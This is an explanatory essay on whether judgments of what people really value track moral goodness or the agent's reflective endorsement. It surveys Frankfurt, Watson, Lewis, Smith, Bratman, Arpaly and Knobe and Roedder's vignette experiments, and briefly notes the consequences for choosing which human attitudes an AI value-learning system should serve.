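# Whether judgments of what people really value follow morality or reflective endorsement, and what this means for the values an AI system should serve

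## What it means to say that someone really values something

Valuing something, in the sense that philosophers and psychologists study, takes more than wanting it. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) introduces the idea with a parent who wants to treat her child fairly but sometimes gets upset and also wants to scream at the child. Both are desires, and the urge to scream may well be the stronger one at times. Yet it seems right to say that she values treating her child fairly, but not that she values screaming.

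Since the 1970s, philosophers have mostly explained the difference by the parent's own attitude: on reflection, she approves of her wish to be fair and disowns her urge to scream. Experiments that Joshua Knobe and Erica Roedder published in 2009 suggest that ordinary people judge partly by their own moral views. They more readily say that a person values what attracts her, even against her own convictions, when they think it is morally good. This pattern is called the valuing asymmetry. Researchers still disagree about its cause, and the disagreement bears on what the word "values" means, how people understand one another's minds, and proposals to build AI systems that serve what people really value.

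### Desire, endorsement and valuing

In this report, the agent is the person whose values are in question, and the observer is whoever judges what she values. An observer might be a friend, a study participant or a computer model.

A desire, in the broad sense used here, is a state of mind that typically affects how someone acts, feels and thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Nora, who desires tea. She will typically make herself a cup, and if she can't have one right away, she will feel the urge to. Nora can desire tea without thinking well of drinking it. The parent's urge to scream is also a desire in this sense.

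People also have desires about their desires, which philosophers call second-order desires. The parent, for example, may wish that she never felt like screaming. Reflective endorsement is slightly different, because it is a person's approval, on consideration, of one of her own desires or aims. The two usually go together, but a person can have one without the other. After a dreadful week, the parent might wish that she cared less about fairness, because caring is exhausting, and still judge on reflection that she is right to care. Accounts of valuing differ over which of these attitudes they require. Newman and colleagues note that the philosopher Michael Smith requires a belief that the thing is good, while David Lewis requires a second-order desire.

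Gary Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) gives some of the best-known examples of wanting something without valuing it. A woman has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Neither places any value on what they want to do. The mother sees nothing in favor of drowning the child, not even something outweighed by the reasons against it. Watson adds that values differ from mere desires in their source, or in their role among the agent's other desires and ends, and can't be identified by looking only at what is desired. Someone may want to eat because she is hungry, because she wants to be well nourished, or because eating is pleasant, but she wants the same thing in each case.

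Philosophers still disagree about what valuing is. In 1975 Watson treated valuing a thing as thinking it good, but by 1987 he was arguing that the two are different, according to the short survey of positions in *Valuing ice cream sandwiches*. Other philosophers in the survey hold that valuing combines a judgment that the thing is good with motivation to get it and emotional responses to it. At least one holds that valuing requires no judgment of value.

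The examples so far can't show whether an urge fails to be a value because the agent rejects it or because it is bad. The parent disowns her urge to scream, but the reader thinks badly of it too, and the same is true of the urges in the drowning and racquet examples. Watson has one case in which the agent rejects inclinations that the reader may not think are bad. He imagines a man who thinks that his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil, and compares him with a celibate who sees something to be said for sex but more to be said for abstinence. The celibate gives up something he values, while the other man, as Watson tells it, recognizes no loss, although Watson concedes that even he might have to admit that indulgence would be pleasant. An observer who sees nothing wrong with the man's inclinations may be less sure that he places no value on them, and may suspect that it is his belief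 about the devil that is foreign to him. She may be noticing something about the man or reading her own morality into him.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Whether this man values sex, given everything that is true of him, is a question about what valuing is. People answer it by giving an account of valuing and applying it to him.

One can also ask whether observers would say that he values sex. This attribution of valuing is their judgment about him, and it may be mistaken. Researchers can study such judgments by asking people.

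Suppose the man asks a doctor for a drug to suppress his desires. The doctor must then decide whether to go by the values he professes, the values she thinks he really holds, or perhaps her own.

What observers say someone values does not settle what valuing is, for two reasons. Antti Kauppinen identified the first in *Lovers of the Good* (2006), his comments on an early version of Knobe and Roedder's paper. He separates a claim about attribution from a claim about truth. The claim about attribution is that, given identical evidence of an agent's attitudes, we are more likely to say that she values a thing if we value it ourselves. The claim about truth concerns what ordinary speakers take to make the sentence "she values it" true. If they have a descriptive concept of valuing, only facts about the agent's psychology matter, whereas on a moralized concept it also matters whether the thing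 is good. Kauppinen accepts the claim about attribution and argues that it is consistent with a descriptive concept. Similarly, if interviewers rate tall candidates as more competent, we don't conclude that "competent" partly means "tall", since height may have affected how the interviewers read the evidence or simply biased them.

Even if the ordinary concept of valuing is moralized, there is a second gap, between how people use that concept and what Watson needed it for. He distinguished wanting from valuing to explain how someone driven by an addiction or a phobia can act intentionally but not freely. That explanation requires a difference within the agent's psychology, whatever ordinary speakers call it. So survey results count heavily against a philosopher who claims to describe the ordinary concept, but much less against one who is trying to say what free action requires.

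Nor do observers' judgments tell the doctor what to do. If she learns that most people would say her patient really values sex, she has learned something about most people. She might still owe deference to his considered request. She might have reason to refuse it on grounds of medical harm, which need not depend on his values at all. Even a correct theory of valuing would leave her with choices, including whether to go by what he values now or by his idealized values, meaning what he would want under specified better conditions such as fuller information or longer reflection. (Lewis, in *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, keeps these apart by treating the attitude of valuing as one thing and a value as whatever we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions.)

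An AI system instructed to serve people's genuine values is in the doctor's position, and someone must decide which of a person's conflicting attitudes count. This problem affects any method of value learning, which means inferring the values a system is to serve from behavior, statements or judgments. A system that relied on behavior alone might conclude from enough bad evenings that the parent values screaming. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes reflective endorsement a constraint on a system's conduct and assesses the course of events by the preferences the person holds at the end. (Those preferences need not be considered ones, so this differs somewhat from approval on reflection.) The system's designers would still have to specify how to elicit or infer endorsement. In *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether models pick up people's deep values or their shallow preferences,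 the researchers decided which were which. They classed achievement and power as values and prompted for preferences that were meant to be shallow. Asking people directly may also influence their answers, if *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) is right that preferences seldom exist ready-made and often form during reflection.

### How a vignette experiment works

Much of the evidence about how people judge what someone values comes from experimental philosophy, which applies empirical methods to philosophical questions. Its most common tool is the vignette study, in which participants read a short story and answer questions about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry *Experimental Philosophy* (Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen 2026) distinguishes studies that collect answers to one story from true experiments, in which researchers vary something and randomly assign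 participants to the versions.

Newman and colleagues reproduce a pair of stories from Knobe and Roedder's work that illustrates the design. In one, Jim lives in a culture where most people believe in racial equality, and he agrees that he ought to advance everyone's interests equally. He sometimes feels a pull the other way, and sometimes acts on it and ends up fostering discrimination. He wishes he could stop feeling the pull. In the other, Jim lives among extreme racists and believes he ought to advance his own race at the expense of others. He feels a pull toward equality, sometimes acts on it, and wishes it would go away. In both stories Jim has a belief about what he ought to do, a contrary urge he sometimes acts on, and a second-order desire to be rid of that urge. What the belief and the urge are about is swapped between the stories. If the agent's own approval determines what he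 values, observers should give the same verdict on the urge in both.

Researchers randomly assign each participant to read one version of the story. This tends to spread differences in politics, patience and habits with rating scales evenly across the two groups. Participants then rate how far they agree with a statement about the story. Knobe's *Person as scientist, person as moralist* (2010) describes a typical seven-point scale, from "definitely disagree" through "unsure" to "definitely agree". The researchers average the ratings in each group and test whether the gap between the averages is larger than chance would readily produce.

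Sytsma and colleagues describe a study of causal judgments in which Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe asked participants about a machine that short-circuits only if a red wire and a black wire touch its battery at the same time. Only the black wire is supposed to touch the battery, but one day both do. Each participant rated, from 1 to 7, the statement that either the red wire's or the black wire's contact with the battery caused the short circuit. The mean rating was 4.9 for the red wire and 2.7 for the black. Because the short circuit needed both wires equally, Hitchcock and Knobe could attribute the difference to the rule about which wire should touch the battery.

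A mean rating of 4 could come from a group in which everyone was unsure, or from one in which half chose 1 and half chose 7. Two groups can also have different means, say 5 and 6, while both agree with the statement on the whole. So a finding that observers attribute a value "more readily" in one version is weaker than a finding that they attribute it in one version and deny it in the other.

With random assignment and enough participants, a gap is good evidence that some difference between the stories affected the answers. Researchers try to change only one feature, but they rarely manage it completely. The two Jims hold opposite beliefs about race, but they also live in different societies, so a reader may imagine quite different upbringings for them. The result also directly applies only to the people who took part and the wording they saw.

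Participants judge whether a word or phrase fits a case. As Sytsma and colleagues point out, drawing a conclusion about the concept behind the word requires a further inference. Some philosophers doubt this inference. The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports their objections that participants answer too quickly and with too little reflection, or that they have a different concept in mind from the one philosophers care about.

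Even if we set those doubts aside, we still have to explain where the moral influence enters. Knobe distinguishes people's underlying competence with a concept from factors that interfere when they apply it, much as a tired accountant may make mistakes in addition while still understanding what a sum is. One way to define this competence is by what people would say if they had enough mental resources and were free of certain biases. Sytsma and colleagues sort explanations of such effects into three kinds, each of which has a version for valuing. In an evaluative concept explanation, observers' concept of valuing has moral content, and they apply it correctly. In a distortion explanation, their concept is descriptive, but their moral reactions or some flaw in the study materials lead them to misapply it. In a mediation explanation, they apply a descriptive concept correctly, but the moral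 content of the story changes what they believe about Jim's mind and therefore which values they attribute to him.

All three can predict the same gap between the two Jims, so researchers can't choose among them just by repeating the comparison. They might ask what participants believe about Jim's psychology, or check whether the gap shrinks when participants have more time to think.

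## The view that valuing is approving on reflection

The two stories about Jim are a problem for the view that valuing something is approving of it on reflection. Philosophers have developed several versions of this view, which differ on what the approval consists in.

### Four versions of the view

Most discussions start from Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), although it is about free will and does not define valuing. Frankfurt uses "will" for whichever desire actually moves a person to act, or would move her if she acted. If she wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her, she has what he calls a second-order volition. She can also want to have a desire without wanting it to move her, and then she has only a second-order desire. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them better if he knew what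 the craving was like. The physician wants to want the drug, but he does not want to take it and may even arrange things so that he can't, so he has no second-order volition in favor of the craving.

Frankfurt then compares three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction, fights it and always loses. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win. The second addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may have the same two desires but doesn't care which prevails. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would take steps to revive it if it faded. In Frankfurt's terms, the unwilling addict identifies himself with his desire to refrain, which is why he can sensibly say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own. The willing addict can't help taking the drug either, but Frankfurt thinks he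 takes it freely, because he wants to be moved by the desire that moves him.

Watson explains valuing in terms of judgment, rather than desire as Frankfurt does. A person's valuational system, as he defines it, is the set of considerations that, together with her factual beliefs, leads her to judge that an action is the thing to do, all things considered. Her motivational system is the set of considerations that actually move her. The two overlap a good deal, since valuing something partly consists in wanting it. When they differ, her motivation can stop her from doing what she most values, and then she acts unfreely.

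Watson identifies a person's values with the principles and ends that she would put forward, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as defining a good and defensible life. The qualification matters because a craving can briefly make someone believe that its object is worth having. Watson also doesn't count every moral feeling as a value. Someone brought up to believe that divorce is wicked may still shrink from it and feel guilty after concluding that nothing justifies staying in her marriage. Watson thinks this aversion is as independent of her judgment as hunger is, so it is not one of her values.

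Jahn and Beck (2023), in *Do you believe in Deep Down?*, quote Lewis's claim that "valuing is just desiring to desire". Together with his definition of a value, this implies that a value is what we would want to want under ideal conditions. But whether a person values something now depends on her current desires, so she can value something that is not a value. Lewis also asks which conditions are ideal and who "we" are.

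Michael Smith thinks that valuing is a belief. In a 1992 paper that Jahn and Beck quote, he equates valuing a thing with believing it valuable, which he explains as believing that we have a normative reason, something that really counts in favor of acting. In *The Moral Problem* (1994) he analyzes that belief as a belief about what we would want if we were fully rational. Someone who values honesty therefore believes, rightly or wrongly, that a fully rational version of herself would want her to be honest. On Smith's account, ideal conditions are part of what she believes, whereas on Lewis's account she can value honesty without thinking about ideal conditions.

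### Where the verdicts differ

Suppose the unwilling addict sees nothing good about taking the drug and wants only to be rid of the craving. Watson and Smith would say he doesn't value taking it because he doesn't think it good. Lewis would say he doesn't value it because he doesn't want to want it, and Frankfurt would say he doesn't identify with the craving. These verdicts agree because this addict's judgments about what is good match his second-order desires.

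The accounts no longer agree if the addict admits that the high is a real pleasure and worth something, though far less than what he loses by it. On Watson's account he then values the high to some degree, just as the celibate values the sex he gives up. Smith's account implies the same if the addict thinks the pleasure gives him some reason to take the drug. On Lewis's account he still doesn't value the high, as long as he doesn't want to go on wanting it.

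Or suppose that after years of failing to resist the craving, he wishes he could give in to it and stop minding, although he still thinks the life it leads to is worthless. He now wants to want the drug, so Lewis has to say that he values taking it. Frankfurt may have to say that he has begun to identify with the craving. Watson and Smith can say that his values are the same as before, because his opinion of the drug hasn't changed.

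I find Lewis's verdict hard to accept here, and Frankfurt's physician makes the difficulty plainer.

The physician wants to want the drug, yet he surely doesn't value taking it. Lewis could reply that the physician wants the craving only because it would be useful in his work, and that only desires we want to have for their own sake count. That reply would answer the physician's case, but not the case of someone who simply longs to be the kind of person who enjoys a thing, while thinking the thing worthless.

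Accounts based on judgment also face awkward cases. Zhang, in *Does valuing ice cream sandwiches make one a true gourmand and connoisseur*, describes a music lover who learned about death metal's musical merits in a college class and has been to several concerts, but decides never to go again because the headaches aren't worth it to her. She still judges death metal to be good, but it seems wrong to say that she values it. Smith might answer that she doesn't believe that *she* has much reason to listen to it. Watson could answer similarly, since he ties values to the ends a person would defend as part of a good life. Both answers make the relevant judgment more personal than "this is good".

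### Why strength of desire is not enough

Despite these disagreements, the accounts share an attractive explanation of how a person can do what she wants and still feel that something has overpowered her. If we measure the strength of a desire by whether the person acts on it, then everyone always acts on her strongest desire, and saying so explains nothing. The unwilling addict's complaint that he never gets what he most wants would then make no sense. Watson answers that "what he most wants" can mean either the object of his strongest desire or the thing he ranks highest, and the addict gets only the first.

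The comparison between the unwilling addict and the wanton supports the same point. Both take the drug because of the same physiological condition, and they may even have the same conflict between craving and aversion. But the unwilling addict loses when the craving is stronger, while the wanton, as Frankfurt points out, has no stake in the outcome and so can neither win nor lose. Because their desires can be identical, we have to explain this difference by mentioning some attitude that the unwilling addict takes toward his desires or their objects.

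The accounts also help to explain self-government. Isaiah Berlin asked what reason there would be, if determinism were true, to hold ordinary people responsible but not kleptomaniacs. Watson answers that the kleptomaniac seems unfree because his desires to steal move him regardless of what he judges to be worth doing. This has nothing to do with determinism, since those desires might arise randomly. Other people can often act on their judgments, even if their actions have causes too.

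An endorsement account can allow that the things a person values most are bodily pleasures. It excludes only the urges that she doesn't endorse. Watson notes that people value some activities only because they have appetites for them. Most of us would think we had lost something if tasteless capsules did away with hunger and meals, even if the capsules kept us fully nourished. Someone who thinks this approves both of having the appetite and of indulging it.

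### Why should the approving attitude have authority?

Watson objects to Frankfurt that a second-order desire is still a desire, and it's unclear why it should settle which side of a conflict the person is on. It just adds another desire to the conflict. A person might be a wanton about her second-order volitions, meaning that she doesn't care which of them prevails. If we appeal to a third-order volition to settle the matter, the same question arises about that.

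Frankfurt saw that the series of higher-order desires could go on forever, but he thought a person could end it by identifying decisively with one of her desires. If a man wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work, he can properly refuse to ask whether he wants to want this, because he has already decided that no further question remains. Watson calls this arbitrary. If the man merely refuses to go on to higher orders, we have no reason to think the desire he stopped at is more his own than any other. And if commitment is what matters, he could commit himself directly to working, and the higher-order desire would be unnecessary.

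Frankfurt later conceded that his notion of decisive commitment was "terribly obscure", according to Peeters in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*. In *The Faintest Passion* (1992) he proposed that a person identifies with a desire when she is satisfied with it, meaning that she has no tendency to try to change her condition. Satisfaction is the absence of a further attitude, so it doesn't start a new regress. Peeters accepts that Frankfurt's later attempts stop the regress but argues that they still don't give an adequate basis for personhood. Stopping the regress doesn't by itself show that a desire has authority, because someone might be satisfied with a desire because she is resigned to it or has never thought about it.

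In Watson's own view, people usually ask first which course of action is most worth taking, and only afterwards, if at all, which of their desires they want to act on. If someone concludes that she should tell the truth, that gives her a reason to want to act on her desire to tell it. Watson argues that her evaluations represent where she stands because she can't coherently disown all of them. She can reject some of her principles, but only from a standpoint made up of others, so if she rejected them all she would have no standpoint left.

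This answer is better than Frankfurt's, but it shows only that an agent must have some evaluations she doesn't disown. Watson also needs to show that each particular evaluation has more authority than the desire it conflicts with. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* contains the related objection that unless Watson can give reasons for holding these values and for ranking them above desire, he has only moved the regress from desires to values. The objection is serious if authority requires the agent's values to be rational. If it requires only that they be hers, she may not need good reasons for them, since people do hold values for poor reasons.

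For Michael Bratman, an attitude's authority comes from what it does over time. As Jahn and Beck report his definition, an agent values something when she desires it and also has a self-governing policy of treating that desire as providing a justifying end when she deliberates. A policy, for Bratman, is a general intention, like the intention to buckle up whenever one drives. A recovering addict may have a policy of giving his craving no weight when he plans his week, however strong it is. Such policies connect what a person does this month with what she decided last year, and they let her make plans that depend on what she will do later. Bratman thinks they represent her point of view because they help hold her life together in this way.

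This answers the part of Watson's objection about orders of desire, since a policy has its standing because it organizes a person's life, not because it is about another desire. It also explains a case that Watson's account leaves out, in which a person judges a life of music and a life in medicine equally worthwhile and then commits herself to music. Once committed, she seems to value music in a way she doesn't value medicine, although she still judges the two equally worthwhile.

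But a man who has worked every weekend for twenty years may still treat work as a reason to cancel anything else, long after he has stopped caring about it. His policy still organizes his life efficiently. Bratman requires that the agent be satisfied with her policy, meaning roughly that it doesn't conflict with her other self-governing policies, and the man may meet that condition because work has displaced the others. Bratman gives a good account of how people govern themselves, but it's less clear that people value whatever governs them.

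### Huckleberry Finn

Even if the agent's considered attitudes have authority, they might misrepresent what she cares about. Nomy Arpaly makes a similar argument, most fully in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), using an example from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck is traveling down the Mississippi with Jim, a man escaping from slavery. (This is not the Jim of the experiments, though Huck has much in common with the version of that Jim who lives among racists.) Huck believes that helping Jim escape amounts to stealing from his owner, and he sets off to turn him in. But when two armed men ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, Huck can't go through with it. He tells them the man is white, and afterwards he blames himself for being weak.

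Arpaly thinks that talking with Jim and hearing about his hopes and fears has led Huck to see him as a person like himself, even though Huck never puts this into words. On this reading, Huck protects Jim for a good reason that he couldn't state, rather than from a lucky surge of sympathy. Arpaly is writing about moral praise, not defining valuing. But if she is right about what moves Huck, his sincere opinion that he ought to turn Jim in is a poor guide to what matters to him.

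A defender of Watson might reply that Huck's conscience is like the aversion to divorce, a leftover of his upbringing and not his own judgment. But besides feeling guilty, Huck thinks about what he is doing and concludes that it's wrong. If we set his conclusion aside because he learned its premises from the people around him, we would have to set aside many other people's values too. Even then, we would have shown only that he doesn't value returning Jim to slavery. We would still need a reason to say that he values Jim's freedom, which he has never judged to be good.

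Later in the novel, Huck writes a letter telling Jim's owner where Jim is. He feels better, then remembers how kind Jim has been to him and tears the letter up, accepting that he will go to hell for it. By this point Huck plausibly identifies with helping Jim in Frankfurt's sense, and he may be forming something like one of Bratman's policies. But he still describes what he is doing as wicked, so on Watson's and Smith's accounts he probably doesn't value helping Jim. The accounts differ on Huck because he has committed himself to helping Jim without changing his moral opinion.

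The defender could also distinguish caring from valuing and say that Huck cares about Jim but doesn't value helping him escape. I think this is the most defensible reply, but it has a drawback.

 

Valuing then no longer covers everything that matters to a person, and finding out what matters to Huck would mean looking at his attachments as well as his considered opinions.

Huck's case has the opposite weakness to Watson's example of the mother and the bath. Readers think well of Huck's sympathy and badly of his principles, so their own morality may make the sympathy look like the real Huck. To check, we could imagine a boy from an abolitionist family who believes he ought to help a fugitive but can't bring himself to do it, because of a contempt he is ashamed of. Readers who say that Huck really cares about Jim should be equally ready to say that this boy really looks down on the fugitive,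 if his contempt is as settled as Huck's sympathy. Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder hold in *Praise, Blame and the Whole Self* (1999) that a person deserves more praise or blame for an action the more deeply the attitudes behind it are integrated with the rest of her personality. This criterion could be applied to both boys, and it doesn't favor good attitudes over bad ones.

### Emotions, habits of thought and the case of Barak

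Huck's behavior and feelings seem to reveal something about what he values that his judgment leaves out. Samuel Scheffler includes both in his general account of valuing, which has four parts as Jahn and Beck set it out. A person who values something believes that it is good or worthwhile, is open to a range of emotions about it depending on how it fares, tends to experience those emotions as appropriate, and tends to treat facts about it as reasons when she decides what to do. Someone who values a friendship, for example, will be hurt by a betrayal, think that the hurt makes sense, and take her friend's troubles into account when she plans her week. Zhang's music lover has the belief about death metal but little of the rest, which would explain why she doesn't seem to value it.

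The elements probably also have to be connected. Zhang describes Peta, who thinks ice cream sandwiches are good because they are delicious, and who wants to eat one now in order to win a bet. Without the bet, she would rarely go and get one. Her favorable judgment and her desire are for the same thing but are largely unrelated, so Zhang doubts that she genuinely values eating ice cream sandwiches.

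Scheffler doesn't say whether the four elements make up valuing or only usually accompany it, and Jahn and Beck argue that this leaves a basic question open. On what they call the surface account, to value something is simply to have enough of the characteristic dispositions to act, feel and deliberate in certain ways. On the layer account, to value something is to have a mental state that represents it as valuable. That state normally causes the dispositions, so they are evidence of valuing rather than valuing itself.

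Their example is Barak, who is at first a devoted partner to Abby. He works at resolving tensions, shares her joys and disappointments, and takes her needs seriously when he makes decisions. Then his work, health and friendships go badly. He starts to forget what Abby needs, and they talk about how much he has changed. Eventually he becomes severely depressed and loses nearly all the dispositions that go with valuing a partnership, but he still sincerely says that he values theirs.

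Both accounts imply that Barak valued the partnership at the start. At the time of the conversation, it's unclear whether he still has enough of the dispositions to value it on the surface account. Once he is severely depressed, the surface account implies that he no longer values the partnership, while a defender of the layer account can take his sincere statement as good evidence that he does. One might object that the depression only masks dispositions he still has, and that a drug might prove this by bringing them all back. Jahn and Beck reply that a disposition to consider Abby's needs when not depressed is different from a disposition to consider them. They admit that people who accept the surface account may disagree about which disposition matters for valuing.

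Barak is the reverse of the unwilling addict, since he approves of something that no longer moves him. On the accounts based on reflection, it seems at first that he still values his partnership. Jahn and Beck read Watson this way, because he identifies values with what a person would articulate in a cool moment. But Watson also says that if a supposed evaluation never inclined someone to act in appropriate circumstances, this would count against its being hers. So whether Watson should say that Barak values the partnership depends on whether severe depression is an appropriate circumstance. Similarly, Lewis's desire to desire could be either an inner representation or a pattern of dispositions.

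Jahn and Beck do not choose between the two accounts. They think the choice depends on what we want the concept of valuing for, and they compare it to a dispute about belief. In that dispute, philosophers discuss a teacher who sincerely says that girls and boys can be equally good at math but regularly underestimates the girls. Philosophers who treat beliefs as inner representations want to explain the conflict between what she says and what she does. Those who treat beliefs as dispositions want to know how she will behave when it matters, and they don't want her to be able to excuse herself by pointing to what she says. One complication Jahn and Beck note is that a person might adopt the surface account because she thinks it encourages honest self-examination, then apply it to herself and find that she doesn't value self-examination.

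The choice matters for rejected urges. The unwilling addict acts on his craving, but he is ashamed of it and doesn't treat it as a reason, so he lacks many of the dispositions that go with valuing the drug. On the surface account, then, he probably doesn't value it, which is also Watson's view. Huck is a harder case, because his loyalty to Jim affects his feelings and conduct over many weeks. On a surface account, his disapproval of that loyalty is one part of the pattern and needn't outweigh the rest. The surface account is therefore a rival to the view that reflection decides what a person values, although both make valuing a matter of the agent's psychology.

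### What the view implies about ordinary usage

If these accounts also describe what people ordinarily mean by "values", we should be able to use them to predict how observers will judge a person who rejects one of her own urges. Frankfurt notes that some people are moved by nastiness when they want to be kind, and others by kindness when they intend to be nasty. He treats both as violations of the person's higher-order desires. He also says in a footnote that second-order volitions need not express a moral point of view, and that a person may form them capriciously. Nothing in his account makes the kind impulse more truly the person's own than the nasty one.

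The same goes for the other versions. Watson and Smith do bring in the idea of the good, but for them what counts is whether the agent thinks a thing good, not whether the observer does. Lewis asks only what the agent wants to want. On these views, a woman who intends to be ruthless, sees nothing good in her occasional impulses of mercy and wishes they would stop does not value mercy. An observer who accepts all this about her should say so, even if he admires mercy himself, and he should be just as ready to say that a merciful woman doesn't value the cruelty she sometimes feels drawn to.

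A surface account need not flatly deny that either person values what their impulses favor, since those impulses might be strong and pervasive enough to count toward valuing. But it must give the same answer for mercy and cruelty when the two psychological patterns match. The valuing asymmetry is therefore evidence against all of these accounts, as descriptions of ordinary usage, to the extent that observers more readily credit the ruthless woman with valuing mercy than her counterpart with valuing cruelty, while believing their minds are otherwise alike.

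## The view that moral goodness is part of the ordinary concept of valuing

Knobe and Roedder tested whether people consider only an agent's thoughts and feelings when judging what she values. They circulated early results in a 2006 draft, *The Concept of Valuing: Experimental Studies*, and published *The ordinary concept of valuing* in 2009. They concluded that people also consider whether the thing in question is morally good, and that moral goodness is part of the ordinary concept of valuing.

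### The racial equality experiment

One of their experiments uses the two stories about a man who believes one thing about race but feels drawn to the opposite view. He is called George in the 2006 draft and Jim in the text that Newman and colleagues print in full. They say the story set among racists is loosely based on Huckleberry Finn.

Some participants read that Jim believes in discrimination, and they rated the sentence "Despite his conscious beliefs, Jim actually values racial equality." Others read that he believes in equality, and they rated the same sentence with "racial discrimination" at the end.

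Kauppinen reports that in the 2006 study participants on average agreed that the George who felt a pull toward equality valued it. They did not agree that the George who felt a pull toward discrimination valued that. This is a stronger result than a difference in degree. Kauppinen gives no sample size, scale or averages, however, so his account doesn't show how large the gap was. (The 54 students and nine-point scale in Newman and colleagues' paper belong to their own replication.)

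Endorsement accounts fit the verdict on the man who believes in equality, but not the verdict on the man among racists, who rejects his own feelings just as firmly. A theory that equated people's values with their feelings would fit only the verdict on the second man. If the two men's minds match, neither theory can fit both verdicts.

The two cases may not match perfectly. One Jim lives among people who are "extremely racist" and finds their viewpoint "more or less correct", so he could still disagree with them about a good deal. Also, people can foster discrimination through carelessness or habit, but it is hard to foster equality in an extremely racist society without at least partly intending to. A reader might reasonably take fostering equality as better evidence of what a man cares about.

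The versions also differ over guilt. In the 2006 draft, as Kauppinen describes it, the George among racists feels guilty about his racist actions, while the George among egalitarians often feels guilty when he helps people of other races at the expense of his own. Newman and colleagues print stories that don't mention guilt, yet they call their materials identical to those of the 2009 study. Either Knobe and Roedder cut the mentions of guilt before they published, or the two sets of materials are not identical.

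This matters because the guilt is easier to understand in one story than in the other. A man with racist principles might feel guilty about harming people because he has noticed that they suffer. It's much harder to see why a sincere believer in equality would feel guilty about helping them. Kauppinen finds the sentence describing that guilt almost unintelligible, and his explanation of the asymmetry relies partly on this difference between the stories. An objection that depends on guilt applies to the George stories but not to the Jim stories, where Newman and colleagues also found an asymmetry.

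### What the question measures

Participants rate only the urge that the man rejects. Nobody asks them whether the Jim who lives among racists also values the advancement of his own race, which he believes in and wants to pursue wholeheartedly. They might think he values both, since people often have conflicting values. Watson's celibate, for example, gives up sex for something he values more. If participants would say Jim values both, reflective endorsement may still be enough for valuing, and the experiment shows only that valuing doesn't require it. If they would say he values equality but not his race's advancement, then endorsement isn't enough either, and the philosophers are much further from ordinary usage.

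Newman and colleagues make the more radical prediction that when an agent's considered view is morally bad, observers will conclude that it isn't one of his values. But they reuse the original valuing question, so the answers don't test this prediction directly.

The wording may also influence participants' answers. "Despite his conscious beliefs" and "actually" both suggest that a man's values may differ from his stated convictions. Both groups read these words, so the words alone can't explain why one group agrees more. But they could raise agreement in both groups, which would weaken the claim that participants credit Jim with valuing equality outright. A participant might also take "conscious" to imply that Jim *unconsciously* believes in equality. She could then agree with the sentence and still think, as Smith does, that valuing something is believing it valuable.

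"Racial equality" and "racial discrimination" are also poorly matched as objects of valuing. Many people profess equality as an ideal, but hardly anyone professes discrimination under that name. Even a contented racist would more likely say that he values his own people or their way of life. Participants may therefore hesitate to say that anyone "values racial discrimination". Researchers could check this by describing a man who believes in discrimination, feels no pull toward equality and has no regrets. If participants hesitate to say that even he values racial discrimination, some of the asymmetry comes from the phrase.

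The verb "values" also causes difficulties. Kauppinen mentions a study by Bertram Malle and Eric Edmondson whose results suggest that some people are confused by the difference between what someone values and what her values are. He points out that he values his parents, but they aren't among his values.

### One story, two groups of readers

Knobe and Roedder's other experiment didn't require matching two texts, because all participants read the same one. The text describes Susan, who grew up religious, became an atheist in college and now believes that premarital sex is acceptable. She wants to have sex with her fiancé but feels guilty about it, and she wants to be rid of the guilt.

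Knobe and Roedder gave this story to a Mormon Bible study group and to people in a Manhattan park. According to Kauppinen's summary, the Mormons thought it good to refrain from premarital sex and said that Susan valued refraining. The people in the park thought refraining was morally neutral and did not say that she valued it.

Both groups read the same description of Susan's beliefs, desires and feelings, so their disagreement can't be due to one group reading about a harsher society, guilt that was easier to understand or a more awkward object.

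In the race stories, one object is good and the other is bad, so the gap might come entirely from reluctance to say that anyone values something terrible. In the Susan story, the people in the park had no such reason to hold back, because they saw no harm in refraining. If moral judgment explains why the Mormons answered differently, people more readily attribute a value when they think its object is good than when they think it is neutral.

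That assumption is doubtful, because Knobe and Roedder couldn't randomly assign people to be Mormon, and a Bible study group differs from a crowd in a park in many ways besides its views on sexual morality. Its members may know more people who left a church and later returned, and so expect a religious upbringing to last. They may doubt that Susan's atheism runs very deep. They may also think differently about guilt. Someone who sees guilt as a sign of conscience will treat it as better evidence of what Susan cares about than someone who sees it as a childhood habit, perhaps even when neither of them judges the behavior morally.

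One could test the last possibility with guilt about something other than sex. Suppose Susan's parents taught her never to leave food on her plate, and she still feels bad when she does, although she now thinks the rule is silly. Suppose also that both groups consider the rule morally neutral. If the Mormons are still more likely to say that she values finishing her food, then the groups differ in how they interpret guilt or upbringing. If the groups disagree only about sex, Knobe and Roedder's interpretation looks better.

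The two experiments have different weaknesses. Random assignment controls for differences among readers of the race stories, and keeping the text constant controls for differences between versions of the Susan story. A skeptic could explain the race result by the awkward phrase and the Susan result by attitudes to guilt, but moral judgment would explain both. This is a fairly good reason to think that moral views influence the answers, though it is a much weaker reason to think that they do so by being part of the concept of valuing.

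### Valuing as a cluster concept

Knobe and Roedder propose that valuing is a cluster concept, which has several features instead of a strict definition. Each feature counts to some degree toward applying the concept, and different combinations can be enough. *The ordinary concept of valuing* cites *Family resemblances* (1975), in which Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis tested the related idea that the most typical members of a category share the most attributes with its other members and the fewest with members of other categories. For example, a robin has most of the features that people associate with birds, while a penguin lacks several but is still a bird.

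According to Kauppinen, the 2006 draft's cluster for valuing includes four psychological features: the agent consciously believes that the thing is good, has some motivation to promote it, feels guilty when she fails to promote it, and has a second-order desire to desire it. Knobe and Roedder add one moral feature, whether the thing "truly is morally good". Observers have to judge that by their own opinion, so the Mormons and the people in the park could share a single concept of valuing and still apply it differently to Susan.

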